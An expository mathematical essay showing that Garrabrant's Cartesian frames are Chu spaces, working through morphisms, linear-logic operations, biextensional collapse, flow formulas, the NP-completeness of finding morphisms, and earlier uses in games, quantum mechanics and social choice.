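Let g send each road in C to the road of the same name in D, and let h send each kind of weather in D to the same weather in C. There are two roads in C and three kinds of weather in D, so the definition requires six equations.

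| Road a | Weather f | a · h(f), from C | g(a) ⋆ f, from D |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | rain | 1 | 1 |
| seaside | cloud | 5 | 5 |
| seaside | sun | 7 | 7 |
| highway | rain | 5 | 5 |
| highway | cloud | 5 | 5 |
| highway | sun | 5 | 5 |

All six hold, so (g, h) is a morphism from C to D.

No morphism goes back. Suppose that j maps the roads of D to roads of C, and k maps the weathers of C to weathers of D. For the country road, the equation would say

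country ⋆ k(e) = j(country) · e for every weather e in C.

The left side is 6 whatever k(e) is, so j(country) would have to be a row of C whose entries are all 6. The rows of C are 1 5 7 and 5 5 5, and neither is all 6s.

A second morphism from C to D sends both roads to the highway and every weather in D back to cloud. All six equations are then 5 = 5, since both roads score 5 under cloud. So a morphism need not be a faithful copy of one frame inside another.

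These two are the only morphisms from C to D. The highway's row in C contains only 5s, so it must go to the highway. The seaside road cannot go to the country road, because the seaside road's row in C has no 6. If it goes to the seaside road, the scores force h to send each weather to itself, and if it goes to the highway, they force h to send every weather to cloud.

In the slides for his October 2020 talk, Garrabrant describes a morphism from C to D as an interface through which the agent of C can interact with the environment of D. He also reads such a morphism as a sign that the agent of D is at least as strong as the agent of C. The equation supports this reading, since every world in row g(a) also occurs in row a, so g(a) guarantees any property that option a guarantees. The driver with two roads and the driver with three can both guarantee a score of 5, and the driver with three can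 also guarantee a 6.

"Strong" is a loose word here, though. If the driver learns that it will not rain, we can delete the rain column from C. There is a morphism from C to the smaller frame that sends every road and every remaining weather to itself. The driver counts as stronger in the smaller frame because fewer things can go wrong, even though she has no new road.

### Five ways to combine two frames

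The names and symbols for five operations come from linear logic. Each operation builds a new matrix from C and D. In the table, A ⊔ B is the disjoint union of A and B, and C* is the dual of C.

| Operation | Rows | Columns | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, C ⊕ D | A ⊔ B | E × F | a · e in a row from A, b ⋆ f in a row from B |
| Product, C & D | A × B | E ⊔ F | a · e in a column from E, b ⋆ f in a column from F |
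| Tensor, C ⊗ D | A × B | morphisms (g, h) from C to D* | a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a) |
| Par, C ⅋ D | morphisms (g, h) from C* to D | E × F | g(e) ⋆ f = h(f) · e |
| Internal hom, C ⊸ D | morphisms (g, h) from C to D | A × F | g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f) |

*Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, the seventh post in Garrabrant's sequence, explains the sum and the product using the example of a mining robot, a drilling robot and an AI supervisor that can override either one. In the sum, the supervisor picks a robot and then picks that robot's action. In the product, something in the supervisor's environment, such as its human operator, picks the robot, so the supervisor needs an action ready for each.

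The umbrella frame with a forecast is a product of this kind, built from a one-column rain frame and a one-column sun frame. We can check this cell by cell using the definition of the product.

| Choice in rain, choice in sun | r | s | Row of the forecast frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| (u, u) | ur | us | u |
| (n, n) | nr | ns | n |
| (u, n) | ur | ns | u↔r |
| (n, u) | nr | us | u↔s |

The entry in column r depends only on the first member of the pair, and the entry in column s only on the second. The result matches the forecast frame in all eight cells.

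The sum of the same two frames has four rows, one for each option in either frame, and a single column, the pair (r, s). Its entries are ur, nr, us and ns. In the product the environment determines the weather, but here the agent chooses it along with the umbrella, so this is the all-powerful agent, with the frame ⊥.

The tensor represents two agents who act as a team, so its rows are pairs of options. Each agent is part of the other's environment, so a column of the tensor must determine which column of C the first agent faces for each option b of the second, and which column of D the second agent faces for each option a of the first. This gives a function h from B to E and a function g from A to F. For every a and b, the two resulting worlds must be the same, so a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a). This is the condition for (g, h) to be a morphism from C to D*.

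Garrabrant applies the tensor to a game in which two players each have a button, and the Earth is destroyed if either presses theirs. Let 0 be the world in which the Earth is destroyed and 1 the world in which it survives. Each player has the following frame.

| | the other presses | the other refrains |
|---|---|---|
| press | 0 | 0 |
| refrain | 0 | 1 |

There are four possible functions g and four possible functions h, so there are sixteen pairs to test. If the first player presses, the result is 0 whatever the second player does. The second player's frame must also give 0, even when the second player refrains, so g(press) has to be "the other presses". The same argument shows that h(press) is "the other presses". If neither player presses, the two frames must give the same world, so g(refrain) and h(refrain) are either both "the other refrains" or both "the other presses". That leaves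 two morphisms, and the tensor has four rows and two columns.

| | φ₁ | φ₀ |
|---|---|---|
| both press | 0 | 0 |
| only the first presses | 0 | 0 |
| only the second presses | 0 | 0 |
| neither presses | 1 | 0 |

In column φ₁, each player faces only the other player. In column φ₀, the Earth is destroyed whatever the two do, as if a third person had pressed a button. This cannot happen if only two people have buttons, but the two frames don't rule it out, since each frame records only that someone else could press a button. The tensor includes every way of fitting the frames together. Garrabrant later introduced sub-tensors, which can remove the unwanted column.

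Without the extra column φ₀, the two players together control whether the Earth survives. Adding φ₀ leaves every row with a 0, so they can no longer guarantee survival and they control nothing.

The column exists because the alphabet W is coarse. Suppose there are four worlds instead of two, one for each combination of who pressed. Then a · h(b) and b ⋆ g(a) can be the same world only if g and h give each player's actual choice, so φ₁ is the only column left. How two agents combine therefore depends on how finely W distinguishes outcomes, even when the agents' options stay the same.

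The tensor also assumes that the team members make separate choices. If we tensor the no-forecast umbrella frame with itself, the result has no columns. One of its rows is the pair (u, n), and in that row any column would need a world where the agent both has an umbrella and does not.

The internal hom C ⊸ D describes D with its agent replaced by a vacancy for the agent of C. Each row is a morphism from C to D, which gives a way for the agent of C to fill the vacancy. Each column pairs a choice by that agent with an environment for D. For the driver, C ⊸ D has two rows because there are exactly two morphisms from C to D.

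| | seaside, rain | seaside, cloud | seaside, sun | highway, rain | highway, cloud | highway, sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same road, same weather | 1 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| always highway, always cloud | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The top row lists the values of the six equations checked above. In the opposite direction, D ⊸ C has no rows because there is no morphism from D to C.

Par is harder to interpret. We form it by transposing both frames, taking their tensor, and transposing the result, which swaps the roles of agent and environment in the tensor. Its agent faces an environment of C and an environment of D at once, and each option must produce the same world in both frames. The button matrix equals its own transpose, so the par of the two players is the transpose of their tensor, with two rows and four columns.

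Par often has no rows. In the umbrella frame without a forecast, it rains throughout column r and is sunny throughout column s. The par of that frame with itself has a column (r, s), where any entry would have to be a world that is both rainy and sunny. No such world exists, so the par has no rows. In general, this happens when something lies outside both agents' control, as the weather does here. Garrabrant expected to use the operation rarely and included it for completeness.

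### Merging duplicate rows and columns

Three of the four rows in the button tensor are identical. "Both press" and "only the first presses" are different options, but they lead to the same world in every column. Merging the duplicate rows gives a 2 × 2 matrix.

| | φ₁ | φ₀ |
|---|---|---|
| somebody presses | 0 | 0 |
| neither presses | 1 | 0 |

A frame is biextensional if it has no duplicate rows and no duplicate columns. Merging all the duplicates in a frame produces its biextensional collapse, and two frames are biextensionally equivalent if their collapses are isomorphic. For matrices without duplicates, equivalence means that we can turn one into the other by reordering and relabelling rows and columns. The 4 × 2 tensor and the 2 × 2 matrix are biextensionally equivalent but not isomorphic, because no bijection matches four rows with two.

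The collapsed matrix is also the frame of a single player with its columns in the opposite order, so the two players together are equivalent to either of them alone. A pair who may be facing a third person with a button is in the same position as one person who may be facing a second. Teams of different sizes can be equivalent because equivalence depends only on what each team can bring about.

The same relation can also be defined using morphisms. Two morphisms from C to D are homotopic if the forward map of one and the backward map of the other also form a morphism. Two frames are homotopy equivalent if there are morphisms in both directions whose composites, in either order, are homotopic to the identity. In the button example, one morphism merges the three pressing rows, and another sends "somebody presses" back to "both press". Their composite turns "only the first presses" into "both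 press", so it is not the identity, but it is homotopic to the identity because the two rows have the same entries. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that homotopy equivalence and biextensional equivalence coincide.

Whether two options count as duplicates depends on W. In another of their examples, an agent can either ask for chocolate or not, in four situations that differ in what is available. The entries are o for an orange, a for an apple and c for chocolate.

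| | oranges | apples | oranges and chocolate | apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask | o | a | c | c |
| do not ask | o | a | o | a |

No two columns agree. But if W records only how much the agent enjoys the snack, with 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate, the rows become 2 2 3 3 and 2 2 2 2. The collapse then has two columns, one for situations with chocolate and one for situations without. It no longer distinguishes between the fruits, because this agent enjoys them equally, but it would if the agent came to prefer apples.

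### Same objects, same category, same theory

"Cartesian frames are Chu spaces" could mean that the two have the same objects, that they form the same category, or that they are the same theory. The first claim is the weakest. It holds by definition, and would hold even if Garrabrant had chosen different morphisms. De Paiva's category, for example, has the same objects as the Chu spaces over {0, 1}, but its morphisms satisfy an implication where Chu transforms satisfy an equation.

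For the categories to be the same, their morphisms, identities and composition must also agree, and the check above shows that they do. For each W, the category of Cartesian frames over W is Chu(Set, W) itself. Only the terminology differs. This is a stronger sense of "the same" than mathematicians often use, which requires only a suitable functor between the two categories. Any theorem about Chu spaces over an arbitrary alphabet is therefore also a theorem about Cartesian frames.

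The sums and products also agree, because they are the coproduct and product of the category. The tensor is additional structure that the category alone does not determine, but the two definitions of it match. The construction on nLab takes pairs of functions, one from A to F and one from B to E, that agree in every cell, and these pairs are the columns in the definition above. Par and the internal hom then agree too, because they follow from the tensor and the dual.

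Garrabrant and colleagues generally treat biextensionally equivalent frames as interchangeable, even though such frames need not be isomorphic in the category. Their reason is that two acts with the same outcome in every case are the same act as far as the agent is concerned. Whether to ignore the difference depends on what the rows stand for. If each row stands for a member of a team, for example, someone counting the members would want to keep identical rows separate.

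A theory also includes an interpretation and a choice of which questions to study, and the shared structure determines neither. The definitions of control and observation make sense for any Chu space, including the library of novels and questions from the previous section. *Germinal* has a 1 for both questions, so the set {1} is ensurable. No novel has a 0 for both, so {1} is not controllable. A librarian has little reason to care about these facts, but they become interesting when the rows are things that someone can choose.

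Other interpretations of the same matrix lead to other questions. Pratt's lecture notes interpret operations from process algebra, the study of how computations combine, as operations on Chu spaces. In another paper, Pratt uses Chu spaces to ask how mind and body could act on each other if they are as different as Descartes believed. Garrabrant and colleagues ask how badly one misaligned member can damage a group's ability to act, and which members are most important to keep aligned. Chu spaces can express part of each question, but their definition gives no reason to ask it.

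An interpretation can also break a symmetry that the mathematics has. Transposing the driver's frame gives a Chu space with three rows, for rain, cloud and sun, and two columns, for the seaside road and the highway. The new matrix is as good as the original mathematically, but it is an odd description of a decision, because the weather does not choose anything and the entries still measure how much the driver likes the outcome. If the columns of the original represent what she does not know, transposing swaps that with what she chooses.

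Knowing that the two structures are the same also does not show which of the older results will be useful. In their 2021 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues state that frames are Chu spaces and that operations on frames correspond precisely to those of linear logic. But they list the connection with linear logic as a topic for future work, and say only that it would be interesting to see whether it proves fruitful.

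## Which results did Chu space theory already hold?

Category theorists had worked out most of the algebra of Cartesian frames long before 2020. Garrabrant acknowledged in the second post of his sequence that it and the third would mostly cover standard facts about Chu spaces, which he interpreted in terms of agency. He seems not to have used some other results that bear directly on his questions. One shows which statements about an agent carry over along a morphism. Another, from the study of crossword puzzles, settles a conjecture in his posts.

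### The algebra he took over

The table lists the main standard results. G is a third frame, and the readings mostly follow Garrabrant's.

| Result | In symbols | Reading for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-duality | (C*)* = C | Swapping agent and environment twice restores the frame |
| Coproduct | C ⊕ D | The weakest agent at least as strong as the agents of C and D |
| Product | C & D | The strongest agent no stronger than either |
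| De Morgan laws | (C ⊕ D)* = C* & D* and (C ⊗ D)* = C* ⅋ D* | When the agent chooses between two frames, the environment must be ready for both |
| Tensor-hom adjunction | morphisms C ⊗ D → G match morphisms C → (D ⊸ G) | A team can fill G's role if one member can fill what remains once the other has a place |
| Star-autonomy | C* ≅ C ⊸ ⊥ | An environment option is a way to fit the agent into the all-powerful frame ⊥ |
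| Biextensional collapse | merge equal rows and equal columns | Options with the same results count as one |

Parente (2024), in *Properties preserved by classes of Chu transforms*, traces the two conditions that define a biextensional frame to Barr.

Star-autonomy lets us describe a frame entirely through morphisms. The bystander's frame 1 has a single row, so a morphism from 1 to C picks out one row a of C. The equation then fixes the backward map, which must send each column e to the world a · e. Similarly, a morphism from C to ⊥ picks out one column e. Composing the two gives a morphism from 1 to ⊥, which corresponds to the single world a · e. The agent's options are therefore the morphisms from 1 to C, the environment's options are the morphisms from C to ⊥, and the evaluation function is composition.

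Some facts about agents now follow without more calculation. If the agent of D has at least one option, that option is a morphism from 1 to D, and tensoring it with C gives a morphism from C ⊗ 1 to C ⊗ D. Since C ⊗ 1 is isomorphic to C, there is a morphism from C to C ⊗ D. Garrabrant interprets this to mean that a team is at least as strong as each of its members, provided the other member has at least one option.

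There is not always a morphism from a team to each of its members. Similarly, "P and Q" implies P in ordinary logic, but linear logic has no such rule for ⊗, because the premise Q would go unused. For example, a bystander who controls nothing (1) and an all-powerful agent (⊥) form an all-powerful team, since 1 ⊗ ⊥ is isomorphic to ⊥. If W has at least two worlds, there is no morphism from this team to the bystander.

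Readers of the posts sometimes worked out such facts themselves. In the comments on the seventh post, one reader noted that there is always a morphism from (C ⊸ D) ⊗ (D ⊸ G) to C ⊸ G. This morphism is internal composition, and it exists in every category with a tensor-hom adjunction.

### Two proofs compared

Garrabrant proved that C ⊕ D is the coproduct by working with individual rows and columns. He wrote down the morphisms from C and D into the sum, defined the combined morphism by cases, checked the equation, and showed that the combined morphism was unique. The nLab article gives one formula for all colimits (constructions that assemble an object from parts), which takes the colimit of the rows and the limit of the columns. Applied to the sum, the formula gives the disjoint union of the rows of C and D, and all pairs of one column from C and one from D.

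The formula works for the sum because a morphism from C ⊕ D to G splits into two pieces. Its forward map starts from a disjoint union, so it consists of one function on the rows of C and one on the rows of D. Its backward map ends in a set of pairs, so it consists of one function to the columns of C and one to the columns of D. For a row of C, the equation involves only the functions for C. A morphism from the sum is therefore the same as a morphism from C together with a morphism from D, which is the definition of a coproduct. Garrabrant's proof uses the same idea, and like nLab he obtains the product by transposing.

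The general formula also covers cases that the sum handles badly. Suppose one frame offers the driver the seaside road and the highway, and another offers the highway and the country road, with rain, cloud or sun in each. Their sum has four rows, two of them for the highway, and nine columns, because the weather could be rainy in one frame and sunny in the other. We can instead glue the two frames along their shared highway, represented by a one-row frame. The colimit merges the two highway rows and keeps only the pairs of columns with matching weather. It has three rows and three columns, and is exactly the driver's frame with three roads.

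The tensor-hom adjunction has a similarly short proof. Let C = (A, E, ·), D = (B, F, ⋆) and G = (P, Q, •). A morphism from C ⊗ D to G sends each pair (a, b) to a row u(a, b) of G. It sends each column q of G back to a column of C ⊗ D, which is itself a pair of functions. These give a column v(a, q) of D for each a, and a column w(b, q) of C for each b. All the conditions together say that

u(a, b) • q = b ⋆ v(a, q) = a · w(b, q) for every a, b and q.

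A morphism from C to D ⊸ G contains the same data. It sends each a to the morphism from D to G given by u(a, –) and v(a, –), and it sends each column (b, q) of D ⊸ G back to the column w(b, q) of C. It must also satisfy the same equations, so the two kinds of morphism correspond one to one.

nLab leaves this step to the reader as an exercise. Garrabrant's seventh post instead has a long proof that the tensor is associative, and it relies on the same kind of triple. He describes a team of three agents by three functions, each of which takes the choices of two agents and returns a column for the third, and he requires all three to produce the same world. Because this description treats the three agents alike, the order in which we combine them cannot matter. nLab uses such triples to define a morphism with two inputs, and derives the tensor from that definition. Garrabrant explained in the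 post that he was leaving the wider category theory aside because his time and his familiarity with it were limited. His proofs are longer, but a reader can follow them without knowing what a colimit is.

### A matrix for almost anything

Pratt uses full embeddings to argue that Chu spaces are universal. A category embeds fully in the Chu spaces if we can represent its objects as matrices so that the Chu transforms between the matrices correspond exactly to the original arrows.

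A two-letter alphabet is enough to represent topological spaces as Chu spaces, with points as rows and open sets as columns. Each continuous function gives a Chu transform between these matrices, and every Chu transform between them arises this way. Let (f, g) be such a transform. A point a lies in g(U) exactly when f(a) lies in U, so g(U) is the inverse image of U under f. Since g(U) is a column of the source matrix, it is open, so f is continuous.

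Parente represents graphs in much the same way, with the vertices as points, and the edges and the empty set as states. The transforms are then the functions for which the inverse image of every edge is an edge or empty. Petrakis (2021), in *Chu representations of categories related to constructive mathematics*, finds full embeddings for structures from constructive mathematics, in one case with the real numbers as the alphabet.

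Pratt used larger alphabets for relations among several elements in *The second calculus of binary relations* (1993). For example, a group can be encoded with its elements as the rows. Each column gives every element some subset of the labels "left", "right" and "result", and the eight possible subsets are the letters of the alphabet. We keep a column only if, for every true equation ab = c, the element a has the label "left", or b has "right", or c has "result". For the group with two elements, we keep 41 of the 64 possible columns.

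The transforms between these matrices are exactly the functions that preserve multiplication. If f preserves it, every column of the target pulls back to a column that passes the test. If instead ab = c but f(a)f(b) ≠ f(c), we can build a target column that doesn't. This column gives every element all three labels, except that f(a) lacks "left", f(b) lacks "right" and f(c) lacks "result". It passes the test in the target because only the equation f(a)f(b) = f(c) could make it fail, and that equation is false. Its pullback fails the test in the source because ab = c is true, so the source has no matching column and f cannot belong to a Chu transform.

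Pratt's result for small categories, those whose arrows form a set, uses the arrows themselves as letters. In the earlier town example, the objects were addresses and the arrows were routes. The matrix for an address has a row for each route that ends there and a column for each route that starts there, and each entry is the combined journey. If (f, g) is a Chu transform from the matrix of address b to that of address d, then f sends the identity at b, the route that stays put, to some row k of d's matrix. The equation for the identity row gives g(y) = y ∘ k for every column y of d's matrix. The equation for the identity column at d then gives f(a) = k ∘ a for every row a of b's matrix. So k is a route from b to d, and the transform only inserts k into the journey. The transforms from b to d therefore correspond one-to-one to the routes from b to d.

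If groups, graphs and street maps can all be written as Chu spaces, then using Chu spaces is no evidence that a formalism has captured agents. Garrabrant's definitions still apply, as they did to the library of novels. In the matrix for an address, "the journey starts at the station" is controllable whether or not anybody is choosing a route, as long as some route leads from the station to the address and the address is not the station itself.

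The embeddings could also be checked against existing definitions. Topologists had already defined continuous functions, so it was informative that the Chu transforms turned out to be the same functions. The morphisms of Cartesian frames couldn't be checked this way because there was no agreed notion of a map between agents. Garrabrant had to argue separately that a morphism is an interface, or a comparison of strength. None of this counts against frames, since set theory can encode nearly all of mathematics and is still useful. But the case for frames as a theory of agency has to rest on what the definitions of control and observation do.

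### Which statements carry over along a morphism

In *Information Transfer across Chu Spaces*, van Benthem treated a two-letter Chu space as a model for a first-order language with one kind of variable for rows and another for columns. Each basic statement has the form "row a has a 1 in column x". A flow formula is any formula built from these statements and their negations using only "and", "or", and the quantifiers "some row" and "every column".

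Chu transforms preserve flow formulas. If some row of the source has a property, the forward map sends it to a row of the target that can take its place. If something holds for every column of the source, it holds for every column of the target, because the backward map sends each target column to a source column with matching entries. Van Benthem proved the converse, that any first-order formula preserved by every Chu transform is logically equivalent to a flow formula. Feferman gave a second proof by a different method in *Ah, Chu!*, and Parente credits Martin Otto with another.

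For finite spaces, van Benthem proved a more concrete version, in which a Chu transform from M to N exists exactly when every flow sentence true in M is also true in N. To build the transform, we look for a row of N that has all the flow properties of a given row of M. If there were none, each row b of N would lack some property γ(b) that the row of M has. Then "some row has all the properties γ(b)" would be a flow sentence true in M but false in N, contradicting the assumption. Repeating the argument for the remaining rows, and in mirror image for the columns, produces both maps.

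This result is for two-letter alphabets, and Feferman listed larger alphabets among the questions still to explore. But the easy half holds for any alphabet, because a morphism preserves the exact world in each cell. We can therefore take "a · e is in S" as a basic statement for any set S of worlds.

"S is ensurable" then means that for some row and every column, the entry is in S. This is a flow formula, as are "S is preventable" and "S is controllable", the conjunction of the other two. All three carry over along every morphism, which Garrabrant derived directly for his frames.

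He also remarked that a morphism requires more than a larger collection of ensurable sets. Flow formulas can show what else it requires. Suppose an agent calls heads or tails while a coin is in the air, and 1 means the call is right.

| | coin lands heads | coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| call heads | 1 | 0 |
| call tails | 0 | 1 |

An agent who can only call heads has only the top row. Neither this agent nor the previous one can ensure a right call or a wrong one, so they have the same ensurable sets. But there is no morphism from the two-row frame to the one-row frame, because morphisms preserve flow sentences, and the flow sentence "for every column, some row has a 1" is true of the first frame and false of the second. For an agent, this sentence means that no environment option rules out a right call. Morphisms preserve this weaker kind of power as well as the power to guarantee.

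Observability behaves differently. "S is observable" begins with "for every pair of rows, there is some row", and "every row" is not allowed in a flow formula. That alone does not prove that observability can be lost, since an equivalent formula might avoid the phrase. The umbrella frames show that it can. Take three frames with the columns "rain" and "sun":

| Rows | Is rain observable? |
|---|---|
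| u | yes |
| u, n | no |
| u, n, u↔r, u↔s | yes |

There is a morphism from each frame to the next that leaves every row and column unchanged. Rain is observable in the first frame only trivially, as it is for the bystander. Adding the option n destroys observability, and adding the two conditional policies restores it. So an agent can lose or gain observability as it becomes stronger in Garrabrant's sense, and one cannot tell from the existence of a morphism what an agent can observe.

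Van Benthem remarked that "every row" no longer causes this problem if the morphism's forward map reaches every row of the target, and Parente proved it. The same argument works for frames. Given two rows of the target, we choose rows of the source that map to them, find the conditional policy for those source rows, and map it forward. When we delete columns from an agent's frame, the forward map is the identity, so the agent never loses an observable set. For example, an agent that can condition on rain can still do so after learning there will be no meteor.

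Feferman's version also has a close counterpart in Garrabrant's posts. Feferman considered only the simplest transforms, which may add rows and delete columns, and showed that any formula they preserve can be put in flow form. Garrabrant used the same special case to explain why a morphism indicates that the target's agent is stronger, since that agent has more options and fewer environments to worry about. He added that other morphisms can be brought into this form by duplicating rows and columns. This supports a general principle about statements that concern only the entries and do not depend on how many copies of a row or column there are. If adding rows and deleting columns preserves such a statement, then every morphism preserves it.

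### Finding a morphism is as hard as filling a crossword

Garrabrant wrote in his second post that he knew of no efficient general method for deciding whether a morphism exists between two given frames, and he conjectured that the problem might be NP-complete. A problem is NP-complete if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly and every other problem with that property can be translated into it. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case. Garrabrant listed the question again in his twelfth post, saying that he was curious about it but that it did not seem very important.

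Work on crosswords has already proved the conjecture. Given a morphism (g, h) from C to D, we can draw a grid with a row for each agent option a of C and a column for each environment option f of D. Each cell contains the world a · h(f), which is also g(a) ⋆ f. Every row is then a row of D, and every column is a column of C. Conversely, any grid whose rows and columns meet these conditions gives a morphism. Finding a morphism therefore means solving a crossword without clues, where the across words come from the rows of D, the down words come from the columns of C, and words may repeat.

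*Filling Crosswords is Very Hard* (Gourvès, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) proves that this kind of puzzle is hard even with two letters. The proof starts from the independent set problem, which is to decide whether a network contains k points with no links between them. The grid in the proof has spacer cells, which we can drop. For example, suppose a host wants to seat two of three guests, and Ben has quarrelled with both Ada and Cleo. The frame D records who took part in each quarrel.

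| D | Ada and Ben | Ben and Cleo |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 |
| Cleo | 0 | 1 |

The frame C has a row for each seat, and its columns list the acceptable patterns, in which at most one seat has a 1.

| C | neither seat | seat 1 only | seat 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| seat 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| seat 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A morphism from C to D puts a guest in each seat and matches each quarrel to an acceptable pattern. Seating Ada and Cleo works because each quarrel then involves only one seat. Seating Ada and Ben fails because their quarrel would need a column with two 1s. Putting the same guest in both seats fails for the same reason, since everyone here has quarrelled with somebody. With k seats and a longer guest list, a morphism exists exactly when some k guests have no quarrels among them. Deciding whether such a group exists is the independent set problem, which is NP-complete.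 Checking a proposed morphism takes one comparison per cell, so deciding whether a morphism exists is also NP-complete, even with only two possible worlds.

Gourvès and colleagues wrote about puzzles, so applying their result to frames is an inference, though the grid makes it a small one. An older theorem supports the same conclusion. According to *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of the complexity of games, Lewis and Papadimitriou proved that filling a crossword is NP-complete even when the grid has no black squares. A 1979 handbook of hard problems credits them with the proof. If words may repeat, this is again the morphism problem, for two frames built from one word list. Similarly, for formal contexts, *Ordinal Motifs in Lattices* (2023) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether one context has a surjective scale-measure, a related kind of map, to another.

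Small cases are still manageable. If C has k rows and D has m, we can try all mᵏ forward maps and check whether each resulting column occurs in C. When D has a hundred rows, that is a million maps if C has three rows and 10²⁰ if C has ten. Gourvès and colleagues also showed that we can't do fundamentally better in general if the exponential time hypothesis holds. Under this standard conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve, the running time of every algorithm for these crosswords has an exponent that grows at least in proportion to the number of across slots, which here is the number of rows of C.

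## Had anyone already used this mathematics for players and observers?

Reading one side of these matrices as choices and the other as circumstances was not new in 2020. In 1991, two logicians called the matrices games between two players. In 2009, a computer scientist used them to describe quantum systems and the questions one can ask about them. Game theorists came closest to Garrabrant's concerns, mostly without category theory. By 1982, they were studying the sets of outcomes that a player can force, which Garrabrant later called ensurable.

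### Games for interpreting proofs

Lafont and Streicher (1991), in *Games semantics for linear logic*, defined a game as a set of strategies, a set of co-strategies and an "evaluation bracket" that assigns a value to each pair. In matrix form, one player chooses a row, the opponent chooses a column, and the bracket gives the entry where they meet. According to Abramsky (2009), in *Big Toy Models*, this is the Chu construction for sets, and Lafont and Streicher introduced it independently. If so, they are among its discoverers, along with Barr and Chu, and Barwise and Seligman.

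They also called the strategies "vectors" and the co-strategies "forms", because they wanted their games to generalise finite-dimensional vector spaces. For a vector space, one player names a vector, the other names a linear map into the numbers, and the bracket applies the map to the vector. If the first player names (2, 5) and the second names "add the coordinates", the value is 7. Topological spaces are another special case, as are coherence spaces, Girard's early model of linear logic.

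Lafont and Streicher showed that these games can interpret every connective of propositional linear logic, including the exponentials, which mark premises that a proof may use any number of times. Some of the connectives have a natural meaning in games. In C & D the opponent chooses whether to play C or D, and in C ⊕ D the player chooses, much as in Garrabrant's robot example.

Their stated aim was to relate the dualities of mathematics to the semantics of linear logic, and their abstract does not mention agents. The players also make only one choice each, and the bracket determines the outcome. *Games in the Semantics of Programming Languages*, a survey, contrasts this model with the "intensional" ones that appeared from 1992 onward. In older results, a model reflects whether a formula is provable. According to the survey, the newer models also represent each individual proof.

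### Physical systems and the questions put to them

Abramsky's rows are the states of a physical system and his columns are yes/no questions about it. Each entry is the probability that the answer is yes for that state. He took this view of physics from a 1963 book by George Mackey, whose doctoral thesis Barr had identified as the source of the original pairs.

For a quantum system, a state is a non-zero vector ψ in a Hilbert space, which is a vector space with complex coordinates and a notion of length and angle. A question is a closed subspace S, such as a line or a plane through the origin. If P_S ψ is the projection of ψ onto S, the entry is

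e(ψ, S) = ‖P_S ψ‖² / ‖ψ‖²

For example, the vector (1, 2, 2) has squared length 9. Its entries are 1/9 for the first axis, 5/9 for the plane of the first two axes, and 1 for the whole space. The vector (2, 4, 4) has the same entries. In general, two vectors have identical rows exactly when one is a multiple of the other, and physicists already treat such vectors as the same state. Merging duplicate rows therefore gives the standard notion of a pure quantum state.

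A morphism sends states of one system forward to states of another, and questions about the second system back to questions about the first, so that every probability stays the same. Abramsky proved that if the spaces have more than two dimensions and the forward map never merges two states, the map must come from a unitary or antiunitary transformation. A unitary transformation preserves lengths and angles, as a rotation does. An antiunitary one, such as time reversal, also takes complex conjugates. These are the physically significant symmetries of quantum mechanics, although the definition of a morphism makes no reference to them.

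The proof starts from the probabilities 0 and 1. The answer to S is yes with probability 1 exactly when the state lies in S, and with probability 0 exactly when the state is perpendicular to S. Because the forward map f never sends two different states to the same state, the question "is the system in state f(ψ)?" pulls back to "is the system in state ψ?", so f keeps perpendicular states perpendicular. By Wigner's theorem, a classical result about quantum symmetries, f then comes from a length-preserving map that is linear, or linear up to complex conjugation.

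Abramsky proved that the map f reaches every state of the target, which most versions of Wigner's theorem assume. Suppose f misses a state ψ. The question "is the system in state ψ?" then pulls back to a question whose answer is not certain to be yes in any state of the source. The only such question is the zero subspace, for which the answer is always no, so ψ is perpendicular to everything that f reaches. Now let χ be a nonzero vector that f reaches. The reachable vectors form a subspace, so f also misses ψ + χ. By the same argument, ψ + χ would have to be perpendicular to χ, which is false.

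Abramsky also asked how large the alphabet must be. Three letters are enough, one each for "certainly yes", "certainly no" and "maybe". If we distinguish only "certainly yes" from everything else, too many maps count as morphisms. For example, doubling the first coordinate of every vector sends subspaces to subspaces, so it counts as a morphism, but it sends the perpendicular vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) to (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0), which are not perpendicular. Distinguishing only "certainly no" from everything else fails too. He left open whether some other two-letter version would work.

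Abramsky writes that questions imply an act of asking, but his model has nobody who chooses what to ask. We can add an experimenter by transposing the matrix, so that questions become agent options and states become environment options. Oddly, under Garrabrant's definitions, this experimenter can observe only the two trivial sets. For any state, there is a question with any given chance of a yes, so every column contains every probability from 0 to 1. Any nontrivial set therefore contains some entries of a column and omits others, which makes it unobservable, as in the umbrella frames. This happens because a frame describes what a choice can depend on, and the experimenter has to choose the question before hearing the answer.

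### What a player can force

In *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*, Moulin and Peleg (1982) studied voting in committees. An effectivity function specifies, for each coalition T and set B of outcomes, whether T can force the outcome to lie in B. They asked which effectivity functions guarantee a stable outcome whatever the members prefer, and connected the answer to the design of voting rules.

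One can calculate an effectivity function from a game form, which is a game without preferences. A game form consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a function h that gives the outcome of every combination of strategies. *Categories of Games and Chu Spaces* (Vannucci, 2024) gives the usual definition, in which a coalition is α-effective for a set Y of outcomes if its members have a joint strategy that produces an outcome in Y whatever the other players do.

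For example, suppose a mayor proposes a bridge or a road, and a council approves or vetoes the proposal.

| | approve | veto |
|---|---|---|
| propose a bridge | bridge | nothing |
| propose a road | road | nothing |

Let the mayor be the agent and the council the environment, so that A and E are their strategy sets and a · e = h(a, e). The two definitions are then:

Y is ensurable: ∃a ∈ A, ∀e ∈ E, a · e ∈ Y

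The mayor is α-effective for Y: ∃a ∈ A, ∀e ∈ E, h(a, e) ∈ Y

The two conditions are the same. Both require the mayor to have a row whose outcomes all lie in Y, so the sets that qualify are {bridge, nothing}, {road, nothing} and the set of all three outcomes. The council needs a column instead, so it is α-effective for {nothing}, {bridge, road} and every set that contains either of them. The same argument works for a table of any size, and for a coalition if the rows are the coalition's joint strategies.

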